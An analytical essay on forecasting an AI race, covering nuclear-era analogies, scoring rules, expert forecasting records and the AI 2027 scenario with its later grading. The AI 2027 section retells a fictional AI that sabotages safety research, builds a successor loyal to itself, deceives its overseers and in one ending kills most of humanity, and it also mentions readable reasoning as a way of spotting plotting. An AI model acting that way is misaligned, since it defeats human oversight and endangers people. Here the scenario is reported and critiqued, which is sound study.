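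They have also been wrong, so far, about how the race would end. Franck and colleagues wrote that without an agreement the path "must lead to total mutual destruction". The race went ahead anyway, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Rendall and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this, because they think deterrence is nearly certain to fail in the long run. By 2026, 77 years had passed since the Soviet test. If the chance of nuclear war were 3 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been only 10 per cent, so the danger has probably been lower than that. But at 1 per cent a year the chance of avoiding one would have been 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent, 93 per cent. We cannot tell from the record which rate is right, and at 1 per cent a year the peace would have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting two centuries.

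### Whether the comparison with AI holds

Governments ran the nuclear race, while private companies are building AI. This makes part of the AI race easier to observe, since anyone can test the models companies sell or give away. Their unreleased work is harder to observe, and some companies stand to gain from exaggerating the threat from abroad, as the Air Force did with its missile estimates. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in tough policies inflated foreign threats.

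AI is also far easier to copy than the atomic bomb. Soviet spies obtained American designs, but the Soviet Union still needed years to find ore and build reactors. Someone who steals or downloads a model's weights has a working system and needs only the chips to run it. The four years between the American and Soviet bombs are therefore a poor guide to how long a lead in AI would last. Toby Ord, another author in Hatz's review, notes that Soviet spies penetrated even Los Alamos. He argues that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build powerful systems, because rivals close behind would leave them too little time for it.

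Several proposals treat advanced chips like uranium, as an input that a few countries could control. Countries that try this could repeat a mistake from the 1940s, when analysts who believed their side's export controls were working discounted good evidence that the Soviets had found a way around them. The parallel has limits, since a late starter may find it harder to create a chip industry than a uranium mine.

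The finish line is also less clear for AGI than it was for the atomic bomb. A nuclear test is unmistakable, and by the spring of 1949 the United States was routinely running an interim network to detect one, according to the National Security Archive. Nobody has an equivalent detector for AGI, and experts disagree about what would count. But the nuclear race had no real finish line either, because it continued after the first bomb with the hydrogen bomb and then missiles. It is hard to say when the Soviet Union drew even. It tested a thermonuclear device in 1953, within the period that Franck and colleagues had given, but had far fewer warheads than the United States well into the 1960s.

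Some critics think the comparison is harmful. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as "a fiction", and that the real race is among companies based mostly in the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows how American politicians use the story to oppose regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules.

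Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being close. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what has failed, and makes bold proposals such as international control easier to discuss. Policies that worked for nuclear weapons but would not work for AI are also instructive. Hatz's argument is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support forecasts that AI will follow the same course. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that people who work on AI already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. This makes the analogy persuasive, which is a drawback if the analogy is wrong.

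The critics could find some of their best evidence in nuclear history. The United States raced to build the bomb against a Germany that had given up, and it later feared a missile gap that did not exist. Groves kept up the race for more than a year after British intelligence had dismissed the German programme as a threat. He could do so partly because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as proof that Germany had stopped. A government that believes it is racing China could write down now what evidence would change its mind.

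## How well experts and forecasters see ahead

Forecasting researchers ask people for the probability of a clearly defined event and score the answer after the deadline has passed. They have tested forecasts of nuclear proliferation over 25 years and forecasts of AI over periods of up to three years. In some of these tests the forecasts were accurate enough to be useful, but nobody has yet shown that people can foresee how an AI race will end.

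### Collecting and scoring judgements

The simplest way to forecast AGI is to survey many experts once. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median AI researcher's forecast for AGI was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. The forecast may have moved earlier because researchers learned from recent progress. They may also have repeated an old habit of placing AGI about 15 to 25 years away, which Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed in 2014. Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded and who agrees to take part.

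In the *Delphi method*, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But the rounds take a long time, experts drop out, and a group can agree on a wrong answer.

A forecasting tournament has many people answer the same questions and rewards the most accurate. Tetlock and his collaborators coined the word *superforecasters* for the top 2 per cent in a tournament funded by an American intelligence agency.

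Most forecasting tournaments use the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question it is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, while always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a person who believes the chance is 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), but 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

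Forecasters need two skills to score well. One is calibration, which means that events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The other is telling likely cases from unlikely ones. A forecaster who gives every country the same average chance of building a nuclear bomb may be perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which country to watch.

The Brier score is less suitable for catastrophes. If one happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1 per cent scores 0.998, which is only slightly worse even though the second forecast was ten times lower. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, recommend a logarithmic score for extreme risks. Under that rule, a forecaster who gave an event probability f scores −ln(f) if it happens,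 so these two would get 4.6 and 6.9.

Averaging several people's forecasts usually helps. Suppose two people give an event chances of 10 and 30 per cent, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.01 and 0.09, for an average of 0.05. Their average forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.04. The average forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, and it improves on that average more when the forecasters disagree more, but it cannot correct a mistake they all share.

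Long-run forecasts also have to account for accumulating risk. If an event has the same chance p every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. A risk of 1 per cent a year therefore becomes 63.4 per cent over a century, not the 100 per cent people get by adding up the years or the 1 per cent they get by treating the century like a typical year. The formula fits an AI race poorly if most of the danger falls in a few years.

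### Forecasts that waited 25 years

Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 what would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could score the answers. Some questions were about whether potential nuclear powers, including Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, would declare that they had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test. Others, which he asked only in 1997, covered 40 possible border changes through secession, war or negotiation.

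On questions about nuclear weapons, experts who had worked on the subject were more accurate than the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057 (lower is better). Over 10 and 25 years, the experts also easily beat two simple rules, one of always predicting no change and one of using the true rate of change, which nobody could have known at the time. The experts were mainly better at telling countries apart. When they gave a country a better than even chance of declaring a bomb, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others.

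Specialists did no better than the others at forecasting borders, scoring 0.097 against 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups' errors grew with the length of the forecast, about 2.5 times as fast as in forecasts about nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that a bomb programme takes years and leaves traces that a specialist can learn to recognise, while a border may depend on a single war or referendum.

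The study was small, and its participants worked under poor conditions. Only four of the 13 people in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear experts, and they spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so they rounded many small risks down, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. The study therefore shows that some people can foresee some things 25 years ahead, but it doesn't show that they could do so for a fast-moving technology.

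The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The nuclear experts said 11 per cent on average and the others 18 per cent, though their estimates for a full century were almost the same, at 40 and 42 per cent. Nobody used one in those 25 years, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking. Similarly, a forecaster who underestimates the risk of an AI catastrophe will appear accurate until one happens, and if it causes human extinction, nobody will be able to correct the score.

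Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for large collections of past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that he could learn little from them. Many were too vague to check. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, but it is unclear what would count as the "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" that a 1964 forecast predicted by 2000. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Few exercises included a simple prediction rule for comparison, so a good record might mean only that the questions were easy. Often nobody had planned to check the answers, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

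Without better records, people argue from anecdotes. Optimists about forecasting can cite the Chicago scientists who predicted the timing of the Soviet bomb to within a month, and pessimists can cite the missile gap.

### Forecasts of AI that have fallen due

Between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. AI advanced faster than either group had expected:

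| What AI achieved | Chance given by experts (per cent) | Chance given by superforecasters (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Average | 24.6 | 9.7 |

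The same surge in language models explains all four surprises, so they are not four independent mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters expected too much of green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore reflect enthusiasm for their subject more than insight into it.

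Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than a rule that forecast no change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about slow trends or rare events that did not happen, and such rules do well on both. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts and may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it was no more accurate than the trend rule.

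The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views of long-run danger to trust. They found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. A weak connection could still exist, since 38 questions on several subjects are a small sample. More answers will be known in 2030. So far, the more accurate forecasters have not been clearly more optimistic or more pessimistic about AI than the rest.

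Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in an AI Digest survey. Most of the respondents were fairly new to AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | Known when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
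| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The first two starting figures soon went out of date when OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24 per cent on FrontierMath and about 72 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. The organisers later added these results to the survey. The accurate forecast for FrontierMath is therefore less impressive, and the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was still too high.

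People were worst at foreseeing effects outside the laboratory. They expected about half the revenue that the companies went on to earn, and more than three times as much public concern as there turned out to be. The revenue figure in the survey was some months old, but that explains only part of the error. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even threefold growth from the correct starting point of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. These errors are a reason to doubt forecasts of an AI race, whose long-run consequences depend on money and politics as well as on test scores. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a year of results did little to settle which group is right.

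AI systems may soon forecast as well as the best people. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a benchmark of superforecasters' accuracy by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Many who expected AI to pass early thought it would mean little, because many of the questions are about weather, sport and finance, and because one of the many systems tested might pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in these doubts. By July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicted that AI would match the best people within about six months. An AI system would still need as long as a person to build up a 25-year forecasting record.

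### A prize problem solved early

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will question the same people every month for three years. It has 60 superforecasters and more than 330 experts from computer science, economics, policy and the AI industry. Because the panel stays the same, researchers can see who changes their mind and who turns out to be right.

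LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and a 60 per cent chance by 2040. The median superforecaster also gave about 20 per cent for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, for 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 81 per cent or more and another quarter gave 30 per cent or less.

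On 20 November 2026, about 14 months after the survey, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed it.

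The forecasts cannot be scored yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and the whole process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem it had recognised as solved when he spoke. Mayland therefore gave only a 2 per cent probability for 2027, and he will probably get a nearly perfect score for it even though Alpöge and Claude had a proof more than a year before that deadline. He gave 40 per cent for 2030. If the Clay Institute recognises the proof by then, he will score 0.36 and the median expert about 0.63. If recognition takes seven years again, both forecasts will look too optimistic.

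Some panel members may have given low answers because of these rules, so the 20 per cent figure does not reliably show what they thought AI could do. Events with a 20 per cent chance also happen one time in five. But the panel's forecasts for programming soon looked too low. Late in 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14 per cent on a test of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. A model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A comment on that article points out that the model solved five problems out of only 15, so luck may have played a part.

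The heads of AI companies have usually predicted faster progress than the panel, with mixed results. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem. Mayland gave this statement more weight than anything else, and it was more accurate than the panel's median, although a rival company produced the proof. But in December 2024 Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Nearly a year after that date, the best models still failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee in Hong's tests.

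LEAP's members have modestly raised their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who had also answered in 2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel also forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, and a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

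The same survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, an even chance that this would happen by 2050. These answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), which is lower than a headline date of 2050 suggests. That date is 24 years away, the same distance as the middle date in the 2023 survey, though the people and the definition were different. The panel answered six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and some members would presumably give an earlier date now.

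A forecast of how a panel will answer can be mistaken for a forecast of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute first announced that experts saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. Someone certain that rapid progress will not happen could still expect 23 per cent of the panel to say it had. The institute revised the report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

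### Forecasts of the race itself

LEAP has also asked about risks and government action, which bear more directly on how a race might go. Its members answered these questions in May and June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity as follows:

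| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The second row implies, by the formula for cumulative risk, an annual risk of about 0.2 per cent until 2050 and about half that afterwards. The panel apparently expects the world to be safer if it survives the first few decades, as it would be if the race reached a stable and tolerable endpoint.

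The question compared worlds in which AI progress turns out to be slow or rapid for any reason, so the answers don't show that deliberately slowing progress would cut the risk to a fifth. AI may be much less dangerous when progress is slow because the technology has reached its limits than when governments are holding it back while rivals try to cheat.

The median expert also gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Some who gave a higher chance argued that AI would strengthen surveillance and censorship. This is one of the few numerical forecasts of how AI might change who holds power.

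The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because both models were already on the market. But it would have mattered much more than the question's exact wording to a company that had used the forecast to judge whether governments would intervene in the race.

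Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a survey from the same months by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. It asked about 360 people, mostly foreign policy specialists in North America, how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Two or three was the expectation of 46 per cent and dozens that of 54 per cent, with only 10 per cent answering near the middle of the scale. Averaging the answers would therefore suggest a moderately concentrated world, which few respondents expected. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61 per cent expected concentration, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Respondents agreed much more about governance, and over 80 per cent expected the rules for AI to be more fragmented than coherent.

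In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from experts being unsure and the other half from experts disagreeing with one another. A single median hides that disagreement.

Disagreement between forecasters is more useful when we know what evidence would end it. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports forecasts of whether effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, would start growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave this a 20 per cent chance and superforecasters 8 per cent. When both groups were asked to assume that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18 per cent, while the experts barely changed theirs. A government unsure which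 group to believe can watch for AI reaching that level, since the two groups would then nearly agree.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same idea to the rivalry between the United States and China in *Future Indices* (2020). It linked several scenarios to measurable quantities, such as military spending on AI research, asked a crowd to forecast them, and checked where the crowd expected a break from past trends. The early results favoured two scenarios, both with growing tension and more military spending. Spending forecasts can be scored within a few years, but nobody can score a forecast about who will "win" the race until people agree what winning means. Predicting the outcome of the race from spending is harder still, and no forecaster has yet shown they can do it.

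## Dated storylines built on measured trends

A dated storyline tries to show how one event would lead to the next, which forecasting panels don't do because they answer one question at a time. Its writers fit trends to past data, extend them, and describe a single future date by date, with a branch where somebody has to make a large decision. Later they compare the story with what happened and move the remaining dates forwards or back. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has done all of this in public.

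### Extending a trend

The project's simplest model, from August 2026, estimates when AI will fully automate coding. By this the project means the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model starts from the *speed-up*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. If the speed-up is now u, the excess doubles every d months, and full automation comes at a speed-up of U, the wait in months is:

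t = d · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The speed-up's excess over 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Wait | Full coding automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
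| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up of 4 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Threshold of 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Although nobody has observed the threshold, it matters least, because raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling. The present speed-up matters most, and people disagree about it even though it is already happening. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average speed-up of 4. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, but thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A speed-up of 1.04 would make the wait 44 months.

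The doubling time also comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 therefore grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model, Mythos Preview, was above the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then settled on 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. More than half of the final figure therefore comes from judgement. The survey result is also sensitive to the first estimate, because the excess was then only 0.25. If the true speed-up at the time was 1.5, the implied doubling time would be 2.7 months.

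The project's full model also extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue and the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete reliably, measured by how long they take a person. Both extrapolations require a guess about the level that would correspond to full automation. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him about the same date. But he chose the parameters for all three and already had a date in mind, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be. The team says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but admits that it may have been biased anyway.

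All these dates are based on the assumption that companies go as fast as the technology allows. The project explicitly adopted this assumption in August 2026, after finding that its members had been assuming different things about government intervention. The model's dates therefore can't be used to predict whether a government will slow the race.

### One future, written out

The project's best-known storyline is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and did it again. Kokotajlo had tried the method alone in August 2021. He got many things wrong but foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs that cost $100 million.

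The plot depends on AI speeding up AI research. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds systems mainly to help its own researchers. In early 2026 these systems make its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a *superhuman coder*, which can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is still only four times as fast as without AI, because experiments need computing power and the AI is not yet good at deciding what to study. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the other half, so even when algorithms improve ten times as fast, AI as a whole progresses only about five times as fast.

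The writers dated the later steps by estimating how long each would take human researchers alone, then how much AI would shorten that time. For example, a step that would take people five years would take six months if AI made the work ten times as fast.

| Stage | Date in the storyline | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 times normal |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times |
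| AI researcher vastly better than any human | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

Meanwhile China has put most of its computing power behind one company, DeepCent, and has stolen one of OpenBrain's models. By September 2027 DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company. When the researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety research, which suggests it had been sabotaging the work. The evidence is circumstantial, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 or fall back on an older model and risk losing the lead.

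In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. Officials give the successor more and more authority because it is extremely useful and China is close behind. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses. The two countries' AI systems persuade their armed forces to build enormous arsenals, then arrange a peace treaty that puts a single shared AI in charge. In mid-2030 that AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

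In the other ending of the same edition of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, and shuts it down. The replacement reasons in readable English, which makes plotting easy to spot, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain loses its lead, so the president gives it most of its American rivals' computing power, raising its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 per cent. The company eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, and the United States makes a deal with China's AI, offering it resources in deep space. The committee mostly uses its power well, though nothing in the story forces it to.

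If two members changed sides, one vote would become the other. The measured trends help date the meeting, but they can't be used to predict how anyone would vote, and the endpoint depends almost entirely on that. The writers say they mostly extended straight lines up to the end of 2026. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in the story, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. They compare predicting what happens after the branch to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

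Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes the deadly ending in particular. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argues that the story gives extraordinary powers to only one side. He says a world with technology advanced enough to exterminate humanity would also have far better defences, so a biological attack would be far from certain to succeed. He also wants individuals to have AI that is loyal to them and runs on their own machines. In a discussion of the essay, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answers that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. This answer defends the story's consistency well, but it does not show that the assumption is right. If researchers outside the leading company found a way to build loyal AI, Buterin's defences would be much more likely to work.

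### Grading the story

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the story with what happened, which most writers about the future don't do after publishing. It gives a pace for each quantity in the story, where 100 per cent means that events moved as fast as in the story and 50 per cent means that they moved half as fast. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 65 per cent.

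| Prediction for 2025 | Story | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Gap between the leader and its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Progress on the software test fell furthest short of the prediction. The best score was 72 per cent when the story began, and it rose by only a fifth of the points predicted. AI's contribution to research was also behind schedule, mainly because the project had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. The descriptive passages did better. The story was fairly accurate in predicting personal assistants that could order a burrito but struggled to attract users, and coding agents that were starting to change programmers' work. Some other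 passages described things already true in April 2025, and the project claims little credit for them.

The figure of 65 per cent depends on the averaging method. Counting all 15 numerical predictions equally gives a mean pace of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but seven of them were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The project averaged by category, which gives between 58 and 66 per cent, because it was less uncertain about computing power than about what a given amount of it would achieve. The result for the length of coding tasks that AI could complete depends on which version of the prediction is used. That length grew at 104 per cent of the pace in the model behind the story, but at only 66 per cent of the pace in the graph that readers saw, which contained an error.

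In August 2026 the project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. Part of the rise may come from the choice of questions, since the project left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025. At a pace of 75 per cent, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028. Kokotajlo calls this an interesting convergence with his other methods, though the match is loose, since his three-number model gives May 2028.

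The worst error was greatly overestimating how many people would tell pollsters that AI was an important problem. The project thinks people talk about AI much more than they did a year ago, but accepts that others should trust the survey over its impression. The chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was also wrong. In it, Beijing merges its AI companies' research and builds them a vast shared data centre, but by August the project had seen no sign of this. The chapter was closer on the technology, since Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones, compared with six months in the story.

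The political predictions therefore held up less well than the technical ones, which matters because both endings start from a race between two national champions. An early sequel, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind. With three companies this close, a single committee could no longer decide the outcome by slowing down.

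The project's rule is to estimate a pace only if events are roughly following the story. But it has no test for telling a late event from one that will never happen. At a pace of 75 per cent, an event dated mid-2026 would be due around the end of that year. If Beijing has still not merged its AI companies' research by the spring of 2027, slow progress will no longer be a good explanation, and the project ought to change the story as well as the dates.

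Accurate early predictions are also weak evidence that a storyline's ending is right. Someone who expects AI research to accelerate out of control and someone who expects it to stall in 2028 could agree on nearly everything up to 2026. Suppose a reader gives the first view a 20 per cent chance, and thinks the results of 2025 had an 80 per cent chance of occurring if that view is right and a 60 per cent chance if it is wrong. Those results should raise the reader's confidence only to 25 per cent (0.16/0.64). Even if every prediction for 2025 had come true, that would have been no evidence about whether a committee would vote to slow down.

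### Moving the dates

The title of *AI 2027* has caused some confusion. When it was published, 2027 was the writers' most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. The model Lifland had helped to build gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he added time for mistakes he could not identify. In 2026 he still thought his figure was better than the model's. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who estimated the same milestone for the project, had a median in the early 2030s.

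In July 2025, corrections to the model pushed its median back by a year and a half. By the end of the year, Kokotajlo expected full coding automation in late 2029 and Lifland in early 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these dates earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, and both moved slightly earlier again in August.

The two men revised their forecast in the spring mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. New results persuaded Kokotajlo that the length of task AI could handle was doubling every four months, rather than every 5.5 as he had thought. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his requirement for full automation from completing tasks that take a person three years to completing tasks that take one year. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward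 by about six months.

Forecasters who move their dates in both directions are at least responding to evidence. But Kokotajlo's date moved by well over a year in a single quarter, when it was only about two years away, so a government that had planned around his previous forecast would have lost much of its time to prepare. The two forecasters also work in the same office on the same data, yet their dates were still about two years apart in the spring of 2026.

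*Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, relies on trends in much the same way but leaves more of the story vague. He estimated that training compute was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms added another threefold, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. He concluded that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027, a deadline that has not yet passed. He also expected machines to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, which is hard to judge. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, yet in the same season no model that Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Whether Aschenbrenner was right depends on which of these a reader counts. *AI 2027* gave numbers for its software scores, so readers could see where it was wrong, which is a point in its favour.

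### Testing a policy by writing it out

Writing a storyline can also test a policy. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests that anyone proposing a policy for advanced AI should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every government and company is acting in its own best interests. A policy that depends on a rival missing an obvious opportunity will fail this test.

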